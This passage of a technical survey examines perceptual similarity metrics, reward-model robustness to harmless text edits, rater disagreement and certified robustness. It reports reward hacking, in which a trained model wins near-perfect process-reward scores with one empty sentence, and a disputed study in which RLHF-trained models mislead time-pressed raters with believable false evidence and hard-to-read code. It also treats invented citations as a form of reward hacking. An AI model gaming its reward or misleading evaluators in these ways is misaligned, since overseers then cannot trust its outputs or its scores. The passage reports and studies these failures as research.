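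The table gives each metric's agreement with human choices in NIGHTS, as measured by Croce and colleagues. The attacks perturbed the original picture in each comparison.

| Metric | No attack | ℓ∞ attack, 4/255 | ℓ2 attack, 3 | Basis for claiming robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% | None |
| R-LPIPS | 71.6% | 16.2% | 26.9% | Results against the attacks tried |
| LipSim | 85.1% | 32.8% | 53.1% | A proof for much smaller ℓ2 changes |
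| Robust CLIP, trained on NIGHTS | 95.0% | 87.2% | 84.5% | Results against the attacks tried |

Robust CLIP is far ahead, but nobody has proved that a better attack would fail. In sensible checks by Croce and colleagues, more attack steps barely lowered the scores, and an attack that did not use the network's internals did no better. The robustness also depends on the images. On BAPPS, the same metric fell from 74.7% to 29.2% under the ℓ∞ attack.

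Their test on pornographic photographs shows the more dangerous kind of error. An attacker perturbed each photograph by up to 8/255 to bring its embedding closer to those of harmless pictures. DreamSim matched 95.6% of the unaltered photographs to the correct category but only 5.4% of the altered ones. For 84% of the altered photographs, the most similar picture it found was harmless and looked nothing like the photograph. Robust CLIP without the extra training on human choices still identified 75% of the altered photographs.

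### What LipSim proves

LipSim is the only metric in the table with a mathematical guarantee. Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *LipSim*, trained a network to imitate DreamSim, but built it so that its output can never move farther than its input:

‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ ‖δ‖

Here f(x) is the embedding of picture x, and both sizes are ℓ2 norms. A network with this property is called 1-Lipschitz. LipSim also scales every embedding to length 1 and defines the distance between two pictures as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, so perturbing one picture by δ can't change its distance from any other picture by more than ‖δ‖.

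A certificate for a forced choice follows in a few steps. Suppose x₁ is closer to the original x than x₀ is. The lead of x₁ is

M = d(x, x₀) − d(x, x₁) = ⟨f(x), f(x₁) − f(x₀)⟩

where ⟨ , ⟩ multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds the results. Perturbing x by δ moves f(x) by at most ‖δ‖, so it reduces the lead by at most ‖δ‖ · ‖f(x₁) − f(x₀)‖. The choice therefore can't reverse while ‖δ‖ is smaller than

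R = M / ‖f(x₁) − f(x₀)‖

If the distances are 0.30 and 0.20 and the two embeddings are 0.5 apart, then R = 0.10 / 0.5 = 0.2.

One version of LipSim agreed with 82.9% of human choices on unaltered pictures. Its answers were both correct and certified in 66.4% of cases for changes of ℓ2 size 36/255, 44.9% for 72/255 and 23.5% for 108/255. These changes are very small. Spread evenly over a 224 × 224 picture, the largest alters each value by about a quarter of one brightness level, less than an ordinary image file can record. The proof covers changes to the original picture only, not to the two alternatives.

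The general bound on distances is useful because it prevents a tiny change from producing a large distance, but it still allows a large change to produce a small one. For example, a network that gave every picture the same embedding would be 1-Lipschitz, even though all its distances would be zero. Training makes LipSim much better than that, but there is no proof that it always assigns large distances to large changes. If someone used LipSim as a perturbation limit, the bound would guarantee that sufficiently small pixel changes stayed within the limit, but some changes within it might still look large or alter the picture's label.

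### Measuring movement towards other classes

Muthukumar and colleagues drop similarity altogether. Their Projected Displacement scores a change by how far it moves a picture towards examples of other classes. A direction u is unsafe at picture x if moving far enough along it changes the true label. In the ideal version, the score of a perturbation δ is

score(x, δ) = the largest value, over all unsafe directions u, of max(⟨δ, u⟩, 0) / g(x, u)

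The product ⟨δ, u⟩ is the distance that δ moves the picture along u, and g(x, u) is the distance from x to the class boundary in that direction.

Suppose a perturbation has length 10 and the boundary with another class is 20 units away. If the perturbation points straight at the boundary, it scores 10/20 = 0.5. If it points 60 degrees to one side, only 10 × cos 60° = 5 units count, and it scores 5/20 = 0.25. At 90 degrees or more, it scores 0. The final score is the highest result from repeating this calculation for every unsafe direction.

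If the boundaries are exact, a limit of 1 never requires a model to give a wrong answer. A perturbation that changes the true label lies in an unsafe direction and is longer than the distance to the boundary, so it scores above 1. Pixel norms lack this guarantee. But knowing the exact boundary in every direction would require the labelling oracle.

The practical version uses labelled training pictures instead. For ImageNet, Muthukumar and colleagues pick 50 examples of each class. The directions from x to the examples of the other 999 classes give almost 50,000 unsafe directions. They assume that the boundary lies halfway to each example, so an example at distance 40 from x puts the boundary at distance 20. They call the halfway point a heuristic choice, and no human experiment supports it.

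### How it compares with DreamSim

Muthukumar and colleagues tested whether Projected Displacement separates harmless changes from harmful ones. The harmless changes were 30 kinds of distortion, such as blur, noise and fog, applied at five strengths to 5,000 ImageNet photographs. Each harmful change was the full difference between two photographs of different classes. A limit on either Projected Displacement or DreamSim could exclude the harmful changes while including most of the distortions. No limit on the ℓ∞ norm could do this, because many distortions were as large as the harmful changes.

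The metric has the advantage of matching DreamSim without a large pretrained model or similarity data. Unlike DreamSim, it also has a score that grows in proportion to the change and a set of allowed changes with a simple shape, so an attack that steps outside the set can easily return to it.

However, replacing a whole photograph with another is the easiest harmful change to detect. A hard test would use small changes that alter the label, and the practical score can fail to detect these. A perturbation can't move a picture farther than its own length, so one shorter than half the distance to every chosen example always scores below 1. The chosen examples are typically 130 away from the photograph, and half of that is 65. At that distance, the changes of ℓ2 size 30 that Gaziv and colleagues used to make people name a different animal would score at most 30/65 = 0.46. Such a change could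 reach 1 only if one of the chosen examples lay within 60 of the photograph.

The score can also be too high for a harmless change. In one of the paper's examples, a distortion of the background alone scores 1.4, and a distortion of the object alone scores 0.68. A limit of 1 would reject the harmless background distortion and allow the distortion of the object. Muthukumar and colleagues correct this with a version that counts only pixels belonging to the object, which changes the scores to 0 and 1.78, respectively. That version needs an outline of the object, which they obtain from another network.

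They also retested six models from the RobustBench leaderboard, allowing only changes that satisfied both an ℓ∞ limit of 16/255 and a Projected Displacement limit. The best model's robust accuracy rose from 25% to 32%, and another's from 4% to 17%. The researchers take the increases as a sign that the new limit removes harmful changes. But their definition of the test uses 16/255, or about 0.06, for both limits, so it excludes any change that covers more than 6% of the assumed distance to another class, including many harmless ones. They also ran a standard attack and adjusted its results afterwards, and they acknowledge that attacks designed for the new limit often give lower scores.

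### What the training labels can replace

Projected Displacement does not need people to compare pictures, but it does need labels, which for photographs normally come from people. It therefore moves most of the human judging to the training set. The benefit is that labelers say what a picture shows, which is what a robustness test depends on, whereas the judges whose answers were used to train LPIPS and DreamSim only said which of two pictures was closer to a reference.

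But the training labels apply only to unaltered photographs, so they don't show where between a cat picture and a dog picture people stop seeing a cat. The halfway rule guesses that this happens at the midpoint. Suppose the two pictures are 40 units apart and people's label actually changes 15 units from the cat. A change of 16 units towards the dog scores 0.8, because the halfway distance is 20, and passes a limit of 1 even though the label has changed.

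Labeling errors also affect the score. If a rose hip in one of the chosen pictures is mislabeled, the direction towards that picture counts as unsafe for other rose hips. Because the score is the highest value over all directions, a single wrong label can make a harmless change look dangerous. Ambiguous pictures cause similar problems because their labels may depend on the answer options and the voting rule.

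In some tasks, the labels don't depend on human perception. A biopsy can provide the label for a medical scan, for example, and Projected Displacement could then score changes to the scan without anyone judging how it looks. Researchers would still have to assume where the boundary lies between one scan and another. For photographs, they could test the halfway rule by having people label pictures at several points along the unsafe directions, especially those with scores just below 1.

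## Harmless edits and human judgment in reward models

A reward model is trained on human preferences to score the outputs of another model, usually a language model. Developers use the scores to train the language model and to choose among its answers, so they want the scores to reflect the quality of an answer and not irrelevant details such as an extra space. Image researchers can at least start with edits that have a small pixel norm. Text has no good equivalent, because almost any edit is visible and changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning. A claim that a reward model is robust therefore relies on someone's judgment that an edit should not change the score.

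### How a reward model learns from preferences

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) uses the prompt "Name two animal species that live in the ocean." The response "Dolphin and shark" is better than one that lists sharks, whales and dolphins, presumably because the prompt asked for two species.

Call the prompt x, the preferred response y₁ and the other response y₂. The reward model r gives each response a number. The Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons, turns the difference between the two numbers into the probability that a person prefers y₁:

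P(y₁ preferred) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the average of −log P over many human choices. If the scores are 2 for y₁ and 1 for y₂, then P = σ(1) = 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, P = 0.27 and the loss is 1.31.

Adding 5 to both scores changes neither P nor the loss, so preferences between responses to one prompt determine only the difference between their scores. Some reward models learn from numerical ratings instead, so the level of their scores also has meaning.

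Developers use the scores in two main ways. In best-of-n selection, a language model writes n responses to a prompt and the program returns the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training algorithm repeatedly adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher. Both methods favor high scores, so they tend to select responses that the reward model overrates.

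### Keeping the score or keeping the ranking

A harmless edit is a change to a prompt or response that should leave its score, or its rank against another response, unchanged. Let x̃ and ỹ be the edited prompt and response. An edit that should keep the score requires

r(x̃, ỹ) ≈ r(x, y)

If an edit should preserve only the ranking of two responses, a reward model that scores y₁ above y₂ should also score the edited version ỹ₁ above ỹ₂.

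| Edit to both responses | Should the scores stay the same? | Should the ranking stay the same? | An exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add quotation marks around them | Not necessarily, because they look untidy | Yes | The prompt asks for an exact format that one response had followed |
| Paraphrase them | Yes, if the paraphrase is as good as the original | Yes, on the same condition | The prompt asks for a poem |
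| Add typos | No, since a careful reader may mark them down | Usually | A typo damages the one word that made a response correct |
| Rename the variables in two programs | Only if readability doesn't count | Yes, if only one program works | Both work, and people preferred the more readable one |

Wu and colleagues mainly test the ranking, because a reader could reasonably lower the score of a response wrapped in quotation marks but has no reason to lower one response more than the other. This is sensible, but it assumes that the edit damages both equally. It also works less well when two responses are almost equally good, because a trivial difference in how the edit affects them could reverse their correct order, just as a tiny change can change the label of a picture near a category boundary.

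### What reWordBench found

The benchmark edits prompts and responses from RewardBench, a test that pairs a better response with a worse one. Wu and colleagues applied 28 kinds of edit. Nine use fixed templates, ten imitate everyday noise such as typos and speech-recognition errors, and nine target code, arithmetic or safety. They tested seven reward models that output a score and three language models that read both responses and pick the better one. All ten were among the best publicly downloadable models on RewardBench, and had 3 billion to 70 billion parameters.

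Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which a model puts the better response first, and guessing scores 50%. The table shows ranking accuracy before and after the four edits for four of the models. The starting accuracy varies because some edits apply only to certain kinds of prompt.

| Edit | Skywork-Reward, 27B | Skywork-Reward, 8B | QRM, 8B | Skywork-Critic, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten quotation marks on each side | 79% → 77% | 91% → 92% | 71% → 74% | 95% → 95% |
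| Paraphrase | 83% → 68% | 91% → 75% | 75% → 65% | 92% → 82% |
| Typos from neighbouring keys in 30% of words | 83% → 66% | 91% → 87% | 75% → 81% | 92% → 90% |
| Python code with short variable names and no spare spaces | 80% → 62% | 93% → 91% | 70% → 73% | 99% → 96% |

Paraphrasing lowered accuracy by at least ten points in all four models, while the effect of the other edits depended on the model. Typos made QRM more accurate, which can happen because an edit may correct a wrong ranking as well as spoil a right one. The drop in accuracy is the share of pairs that went from right to wrong minus the share that went from wrong to right, so it understates how often an edit changed a ranking. For example, a model whose accuracy stays at 95% may have reversed its ranking on up to 10% of the pairs, half in each direction.

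The most convincing failures come from replacing letters with lookalikes, such as a Latin "e" with a Cyrillic one, which is the closest text equivalent of an unnoticed change to a photograph. Readers see the same text, so their preference can't change, but the 70B model's accuracy fell from 92% to 59%.

Larger drops came from edits that differed between the two responses. When Wu and colleagues added the comment "# bad" to every line of the working program and "# good" to every line of the faulty one, eight of the ten models fell below 50%. The comments don't affect what the programs do. A person might still score the working program somewhat lower, since a misleading comment is a real flaw, but that flaw would not justify ranking it below a program that fails.

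In RewardBench's arithmetic problems, the correct solution always puts its answer in a box and the wrong one puts it under a heading. Swapping the two formats reduced one model's accuracy from 95% to 73%, which suggests that it had partly learned to choose the boxed answer.

### Who checked that the meaning stayed the same

Wu and colleagues relied on three safeguards. For the templates, they reasoned that the added text could not change the meaning. That assumption is safe for quotation marks, but a template can contain mistakes. One template encodes the prompt by moving each letter two places along the alphabet, but the printed example gives the shift as 13 places. A reader who used that number to decode the prompt would get nonsense.

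Wu and colleagues told a language model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, to keep the meaning completely the same when paraphrasing. For three other edits (translating a text into Spanish and back, converting it to speech and back, and deleting a word), they required a similarity score of at least 0.7 and tried again if an edit fell short. A network called the Universal Sentence Encoder turns each text into an embedding, as CLIP does for pictures, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. Identical texts score 1. Like LPIPS, which compares pictures, the score can miss a small change that matters. In one of their examples, speech conversion turned "Dolphin and shark" into "Dolphin in Shark", which no longer clearly names two animals.

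Wu and colleagues barely used human judgment to check that the edits were harmless. They acknowledge that they have no strict guarantee of equivalence for edits made by other models, and say the results looked reasonable in "some small-scale manual checks". They don't report how many texts they checked or how many failed. The paraphrase results are harder to interpret than those for lookalike letters, because some of the lost accuracy may come from paraphrases that made the better response worse.

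### What readers make of altered text

Studies of attacks on text classifiers give reason to worry about unchecked edits. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) examined two attacks that replace words with supposed synonyms until a classifier misjudges whether a review is positive. One attack changed "riveting" to "baffling" and "ride" to "motorbike". For each attack and dataset, online workers rated 100 altered reviews, with ten workers per review, on whether the changes preserved the original meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The averages were 3.28 for TextFooler and 2.70 for the other attack, both below 4 ("agree").

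Morris and colleagues warn that people call two sentences "similar" when most of their words match, even if their meanings differ, so the researchers asked explicitly about meaning.

"Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language" used human ratings to choose stricter limits for TextFooler. Each replacement word had to have a similarity of at least 0.9 to the original word, each altered text had to have a similarity of at least 0.98 to the original text, and a grammar checker was added. The average ratings rose to between 3.94 and 4.18, but the attack's success rate fell from 85–95% to 5–15%. Most of its earlier successes had used edits that the new limits exclude. This doesn't prove that all the excluded edits changed the meaning, because a strict filter also rejects edits that preserve it.

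The 0.98 limit is not directly comparable with the 0.7 in reWordBench, since the two studies used different encoders. When Morris and colleagues removed the limit on individual words but kept the 0.98 limit on whole texts, the attack succeeded 53% to 87% of the time. They did not ask people to rate those texts, but the result shows that the whole-text limit is not enough by itself. Two long texts can score as nearly identical even when one important word differs.

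Preserving a text's meaning is a stricter requirement than preserving its label. In *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), which introduced TextFooler, people's labels for the original and altered texts agreed 92% of the time for film reviews and 85% for a task about whether one sentence follows from another. This is consistent with the lower ratings for meaning, because a review can lose much of what it said and still be clearly negative. For *TCAB* (2022), a collection of attacked texts, five workers labelled each of 5,581 altered texts to test whether the label had survived. The paper calls this a narrow aspect of meaning. Some attacks changed the label too, including one that replaced "amateurish" with "enthusiastic" and turned a negative review into a positive one.

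An edit that preserves a label such as "positive" is not necessarily harmless for a reward model, because a response's score depends on whether it is accurate, complete and clear. A paraphrase can damage any of these without changing the response's topic or tone.

*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) reports a larger study with 378 participants, nine attacks and over 3,000 short reviews. Participants gave the correct label to 88.78% of the original texts and 71.86% of the altered ones. The researchers conclude that people would assign 28.14% of the altered texts to a different class. But participants also mislabeled 11.22% of the originals, so the attacks account for only about 17 points. This drop ranged from almost nothing for some attacks to over 30 points for two. Participants gave meaning preservation an average rating of 2.11 on a scale from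 1 ("no") to 4 ("yes").

Dyrmishi and colleagues found no correlation between the number of words an attack changed and whether people still gave the correct label, so a cap on changed words would be a poor perturbation limit. Automatic grammar checks were also a poor substitute for human readers. A program found errors in 17.7% of the altered texts, while people reported newly introduced errors in 40.6%.

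People who edit text by hand to fool a classifier don't necessarily preserve the text's label better than algorithms do. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), only 58% of the human-written attacks kept the original sentiment, compared with over 80% for each algorithm.

Newer studies often let a language model judge equivalence and have people check a sample. In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026), two people checked 150 altered texts. Their chance-corrected agreement with the model (κ) was 0.68 and 0.64 on whether the meaning had stayed the same, and 0.80 and 0.86 on whether an answer contained made-up claims. The equivalence judgments were less reliable, although the attack's validity depends on them.

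In *Beyond Global Scalars* (2026), a study of programs that detect machine-written text, three people checked 300 rewritten passages and found that at least 92% stayed fluent and on topic. This check suits a detector, since a slight shift in meaning doesn't change who wrote the text, but it would be too weak for a reward model, because a wrong answer can stay on topic.

### Training a reward model on paraphrases

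Wu and colleagues also tried to make a reward model more robust. For each response y with a rating s in the training data, they had Llama-3-70B-Instruct write a paraphrase ỹ, and they minimised

(r(x, y) − s)² + α · (r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²

The first term makes the score match the rating. The second penalises differences between the scores for the original and the paraphrase, and α, set to 10, controls the strength of the penalty. The table compares reward models trained with and without the penalty, with results averaged over all the edits.

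| Type of prompt | Standard training, before → after edits | With the paraphrase penalty, before → after edits |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 93.6% → 78.3% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Difficult conversation | 70.6% → 54.1% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Code and arithmetic | 86.6% → 65.9% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

On conversations, the drop in accuracy shrank from 15.3 points to 7.9. Of that 7.4-point improvement, 4.3 points came from higher accuracy on edited text and 3.1 from lower accuracy on unedited text. On safety prompts, the drop shrank only because accuracy fell more on unedited text than on edited text. The method raised accuracy on edited text for the other three types of prompt, including with edits not used in training.

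Responses chosen by the new reward model, or written by a language model trained with it, beat those obtained with the standard reward model in up to 59% of comparisons. Llama-3-70B-Instruct judged the responses and had also written the paraphrases used for training, so its preferences may have influenced both the training data and the results. No people judged the responses.

The penalty also assumes that the paraphrases preserve meaning. If a paraphrase turns a correct answer into a wrong one, the penalty trains the reward model to give both the same score. This is excessive invariance, and it would be scored as a success on a test that uses paraphrases from the same source.

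### Testing style and logic together

A reward model that gives every response the same score would pass any test that only checks whether harmless edits leave the score unchanged, so researchers also need edits that should change it. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of edit in *Reward Under Attack*, using two mathematics models with 7 billion parameters each. Both are process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. Skywork's model estimates the chance of success after each step, so they used its last score for the whole solution. Qwen's model is designed to find the first error, so they used its lowest score.

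The first four edits in the table should not change the score, and Tiwari and colleagues expect the last four to lower it. The numbers are average changes in score on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Edit | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the steps | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Make them wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Make them more concise | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reorder the text within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
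| Pair the solution with an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Change the numbers in the question only | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Insert a false assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Both models were almost unaffected by style, but they responded unevenly to broken logic. Skywork barely lowered the score for a false assumption, and neither model reacted strongly to an unrelated question. However, the paper's main text says Skywork reliably lowered the score for an unrelated question, typically by about 0.8, while Qwen largely missed the mismatch. Its averages suggest the opposite, so it is unclear which model handles unrelated questions better.

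Some of the small changes in the lower half of the table are not mistakes. For example, a solution can contain an unjustified assumption that no later step uses. Removing the question leaves no clear correct score, much as a ruined picture has no correct label.

Tiwari and colleagues' method of checking the edits could also favour their conclusion. GPT-4o generated the edits and confirmed that each had the intended effect. People then reviewed only the pairs whose score had changed by more than 0.5. If a faulty rephrasing altered the mathematics but not the score, it went unreviewed and counted as evidence that the model ignores style. Nobody reviewed harmless inserted assumptions that left the score the same either, and these counted as failures to detect bad logic. Reviewing a random sample of all pairs would have avoided this. The bias is probably small for the style edits, since GPT-4o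 had screened them, but it could matter for the false assumptions.

Tiwari and colleagues next used process reward models to train a small language model on competition problems. With Qwen's model as the judge, the small model learned to write a single sentence announcing that it would solve the problem step by step. The sentence contains no error, so it received a nearly perfect score, but accuracy fell to zero. With a smaller Skywork model as the judge, scores rose above 0.8 while accuracy never exceeded about 4%.

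They then rephrased the second run's solutions to new problems. The average score, which had been 0.246 before training, fell from 0.641 to 0.472, so rephrasing removed 43% of the gain (0.169 of 0.395). The same kind of edit had lowered the scores of ordinary solutions by only 0.02. The comparison is imperfect because the earlier test used the larger Skywork model, but it suggests that style can have little effect on a reward model's scores for ordinary text and still raise its scores for text that a training algorithm has optimised.

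### When the raters disagree

Checking an edit with human raters works best when they agree about the original. In the digit experiment by Tramèr and colleagues, all raters agreed on 98 of 100 unaltered images, so a new majority label was strong evidence that the alteration had changed the digit. People rarely agree that much about text. Morris and colleagues found that when ten people rated whether an altered review had kept its meaning, only about five on average chose the most common of the five possible answers. Some of that disagreement is mild, such as the difference between "agree" and "strongly agree".

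People disagree even on questions that have a definite answer. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), programmers judged whether pieces of code were correct, and different programmers' verdicts had a correlation of 0.63. If half the verdicts were "correct", two programmers would agree on about 82% of the programs.

Disagreement among raters makes it hard to verify that an edit is harmless. Suppose 60% of people prefer the first of two responses, and an edit changes no one's preference. If one random person compares the originals and another compares the edited versions, they will choose differently 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the time. Replacing each person with a majority vote of five lowers this only to 43%. A study of ranking therefore needs many raters for each close pair, or a control group that compares the unedited responses twice.

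The Bradley–Terry formula predicts some disagreement between people. A score difference of 1 corresponds to a 73% to 27% split, in which two random people would agree about 61% of the time. If everyone always agreed, as they nearly did on the digits, training could keep lowering the loss by pushing the scores apart without limit. But when each pair has only one human choice, the data don't show whether people would have been nearly unanimous or almost evenly split.

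Disagreement among human raters sets a noise ceiling for reward models, as it does for image classifiers. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, trained a reward model that matched 63% of the human choices between paired responses in a test set from Anthropic, an AI company. Without knowing the ceiling for those pairs, we can't tell how much of the remaining 37% comes from model error rather than human disagreement.

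### When people prefer the wrong things

Raters can also agree for a bad reason. Wen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people approved of flawed answers because the answers were assertive, flattering or long. Wu and colleagues note that if the preferred responses in a dataset tend to be the longer ones, a reward model may learn to reward length.

Using human judgment to decide which edits are harmless creates a problem for reward models that image tests mostly avoid. Suppose an edit pads an answer with empty sentences and most raters prefer the padded version. If human preference defines the correct ranking, the edit was not harmless, and a reward model is right to raise the score. If padding should not count, the raters are wrong, and a reward model that raises the score has learned their mistake. Pathmanathan and Huang took the second view when they tested reward models on wordiness,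 capital letters, repetition and misspellings. They also generated new responses to find cases that a reward model scores wrongly, and had Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 decide whether each one still belonged with the preferred or the rejected responses. This replaces the raters' habits with those of two language models.

A more defensible standard is what competent people would conclude after enough time to check. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) gives an example in which this standard and ordinary preference give different results. An answer with invented references looks as well sourced as one with real references until someone looks them up, and the paper describes this checking as the expensive step that preference collection skips. Replacing a real reference with an invented one would therefore look like a harmless edit to most raters.

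### Raters with three minutes

Wen and colleagues measured how well people judge answers under time pressure. In one task, 35 experienced readers saw a passage of about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,800 words), a question with two possible answers, and a language model's argument for one of them. They had three minutes to choose the correct answer, although the passage alone would take about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary speed. In the other task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests.

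Both tasks had a better standard for comparison. Three to five people without a time limit had settled the answers to the reading questions, and the programs had an average of 34 tests each. The researchers compared the same language models before and after RLHF. For the reading task, they used two reward models, one trained on judgments of similar arguments and one on general preferences from a public chatbot-comparison site.

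| Task and reward | Wrong answers that people approved, before → after RLHF | All judgments that were wrong, before → after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

People approved more of the models' answers after RLHF, although the answers were barely more accurate. Wen and colleagues conclude that RLHF taught the models to mislead people. In the reading task, the trained models wrote more consistent arguments and more believable false evidence. In the programming task, they wrote code that was harder to read but passed the simple tests people tend to try.

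Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute this conclusion in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. They reviewed the code and found what they call major bugs that made the training unrealistic and especially easy to exploit. After correcting one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims. They say their own evidence is only partial, but that the bugs are enough to put the original conclusions in doubt. Until someone repeats the other experiments with corrected training, the increases in the table are weak evidence about RLHF in general.

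The error rates from before RLHF depend less on the disputed training, and they are already high. Readers were wrong 41% to 43% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing between two answers. The study had no group with unlimited time, so it can't separate the effect of the time limit from that of the persuasive arguments. Giving more time to the people who supply the training data may not be enough, since the task-specific reward model had learned from judgments made without a time limit.

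Wen and colleagues had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. This rule had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, while actual correctness had a correlation of only 0.49. A reward model that imitated these raters perfectly would therefore have tracked passing the two tests more closely than correctness.

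### Using a "gold" reward model in place of people

Researchers who study how a language model exploits a reward model need far more judgments than people can provide, so they often use a second, large reward model, called the gold model, and treat its scores as the truth. The gold model labels pairs of responses, and a smaller proxy model learns from those labels. The researchers then measure the gold score as they train a language model to raise the proxy's score. If the proxy's score keeps rising while the gold score falls, the language model is exploiting the proxy's errors. Tiwari and colleagues summarise a study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who found that larger reward models delay the decline but don't prevent it.

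A gold model answers instantly and gives the same answer every time, which makes preferences look as settled as the labels of clean digits. It can't show how far its own scores are from human judgment. For any response,

proxy − people = (proxy − gold) + (gold − people)

The experiment measures only the difference between the proxy and the gold model. If the gold model overrates long answers, the proxy will learn to do the same, and the measured error can be zero even though both are wrong.

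A gold model is even less reliable for judging harmless edits, because it is also a reward model. The models tested in reWordBench lost accuracy at every size, and lookalike letters that no reader would notice reversed many of their rankings. If a gold model's score fell after such an edit, the experiment would wrongly record a loss of quality, although people would see identical text. For code and arithmetic, researchers can use thorough tests or known answers instead. For open-ended responses, they need enough people to separate the effect of an edit from ordinary disagreement, and those people need enough time to check the claims.

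## What a robustness certificate for a reward model can establish

Benchmarks such as reWordBench show how reward models respond to the edits that researchers tried. A certificate would cover every edit in a defined set, including those nobody tried. It could prove, for example, that no allowed edit reverses the ranking of two responses. But it would not prove that the edits are harmless or that the original ranking was right. The digit certificate that human raters contradicted also did not prove that the changes it allowed were harmless.

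### How randomized smoothing works

Randomized smoothing turns almost any classifier, however large, into one that researchers can certify. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, describe the procedure:

1. Make many copies of the input x and add random noise to every number in each copy. The noise follows a normal (Gaussian) distribution with standard deviation σ.
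2. Run the original classifier f on every copy.
3. Return the class that f gives most often.

This majority vote is a new classifier, g. If there are two classes and f gives the winning one with probability p, then g's answer can't change while the change to x has an ℓ2 size below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. If σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, then Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28 and R = 0.64.

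The proof looks for the worst classifier consistent with p. Changing x by δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The classifier that loses the most votes has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, and its share of votes for the original class falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

In the example, a change of size 0.3 could cut the share from 90% to 75%, and a change of size 0.64 could cut it to 50%, where the majority may switch. The share falls no further than this for any other classifier with the same p, so the guarantee holds for any f.

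The guarantee covers the majority vote g, not f, so a developer who certifies g also has to use it. Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each picture. Their procedure gives no certificate when the vote is too close, and any radius it does give has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower bound on p is only 0.99993, which limits the radius to about 3.8σ.

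More noise allows a larger radius but makes pictures harder to recognise. On ImageNet, the best certified accuracy was 49% at a radius of 0.5 and 12% at a radius of 3. The noise needed for the larger radius lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 67% to 44%.

### From picture classes to reward margins

A reward model that compares two responses works like a two-class classifier. Its margin is

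m = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

and the sign of m shows which response it prefers. Nobody can add Gaussian noise to words, but a developer can add it to the embeddings that a language model computes from them. If the margin stays positive for 90% of noisy copies at σ = 0.5, no change to the embeddings smaller than 0.64 can reverse the majority preference.

If the margin m is a linear function of the embeddings with weights w, the radius simplifies to |m| / ‖w‖, the exact distance to the nearest point where the two responses tie, and can be computed without sampling noise. For example, a margin of 1 and a weight vector of length 2 give a radius of 0.5.

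Even when the sign of the difference between two scores is certified, both scores can still rise or fall together. For a score between 0 and 1, a later result that Cohen and colleagues cite also limits how far the average over noisy copies can move. At σ = 0.5, an average score of 0.90 must stay between 0.78 and 0.96 if the embeddings move by 0.25.

These distances are harder to relate to a reader's judgment. The radius of 0.64 alone isn't enough to tell which texts lie inside it. Swapping in a synonym might move the embeddings by more than 0.64, while deleting the word "not" might move them by less. Someone would have to work out which edits fit within the radius and then ask people whether those edits are harmless.

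### Certifying the sign of an advantage

Some RLHF algorithms generate K responses to the same prompt and compare their scores. The advantage of response j is its score minus the group's average score. Training makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) assume that reward hacking, in which scores rise but responses don't improve, often comes from advantages with the wrong sign. They calculate how much the reward model's parameters would have to change to flip each sign, while the text stays the same.

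Reward models commonly calculate the final score as w·h + b. The list h contains features that the network extracts from the prompt and response, and w contains the weights of the last layer. If h̄ is the group's average feature list, changing w by δ changes the advantage A_j by δ·(h_j − h̄). The sign can't flip while the change to w is smaller than

Δ_j = |A_j| / ‖h_j − h̄‖

Randomized smoothing gives the same radius if the noise is added to w, because the advantage is linear in w.

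| What changes | Radius | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The last layer's weights | Size of the advantage divided by ‖h_j − h̄‖ | Exact, for fixed responses and features |
| All of the reward model's parameters | Size of the advantage divided by the length of its gradient | First-order approximation, too expensive to compute for larger models |
| The words of a response | None | Not certified |

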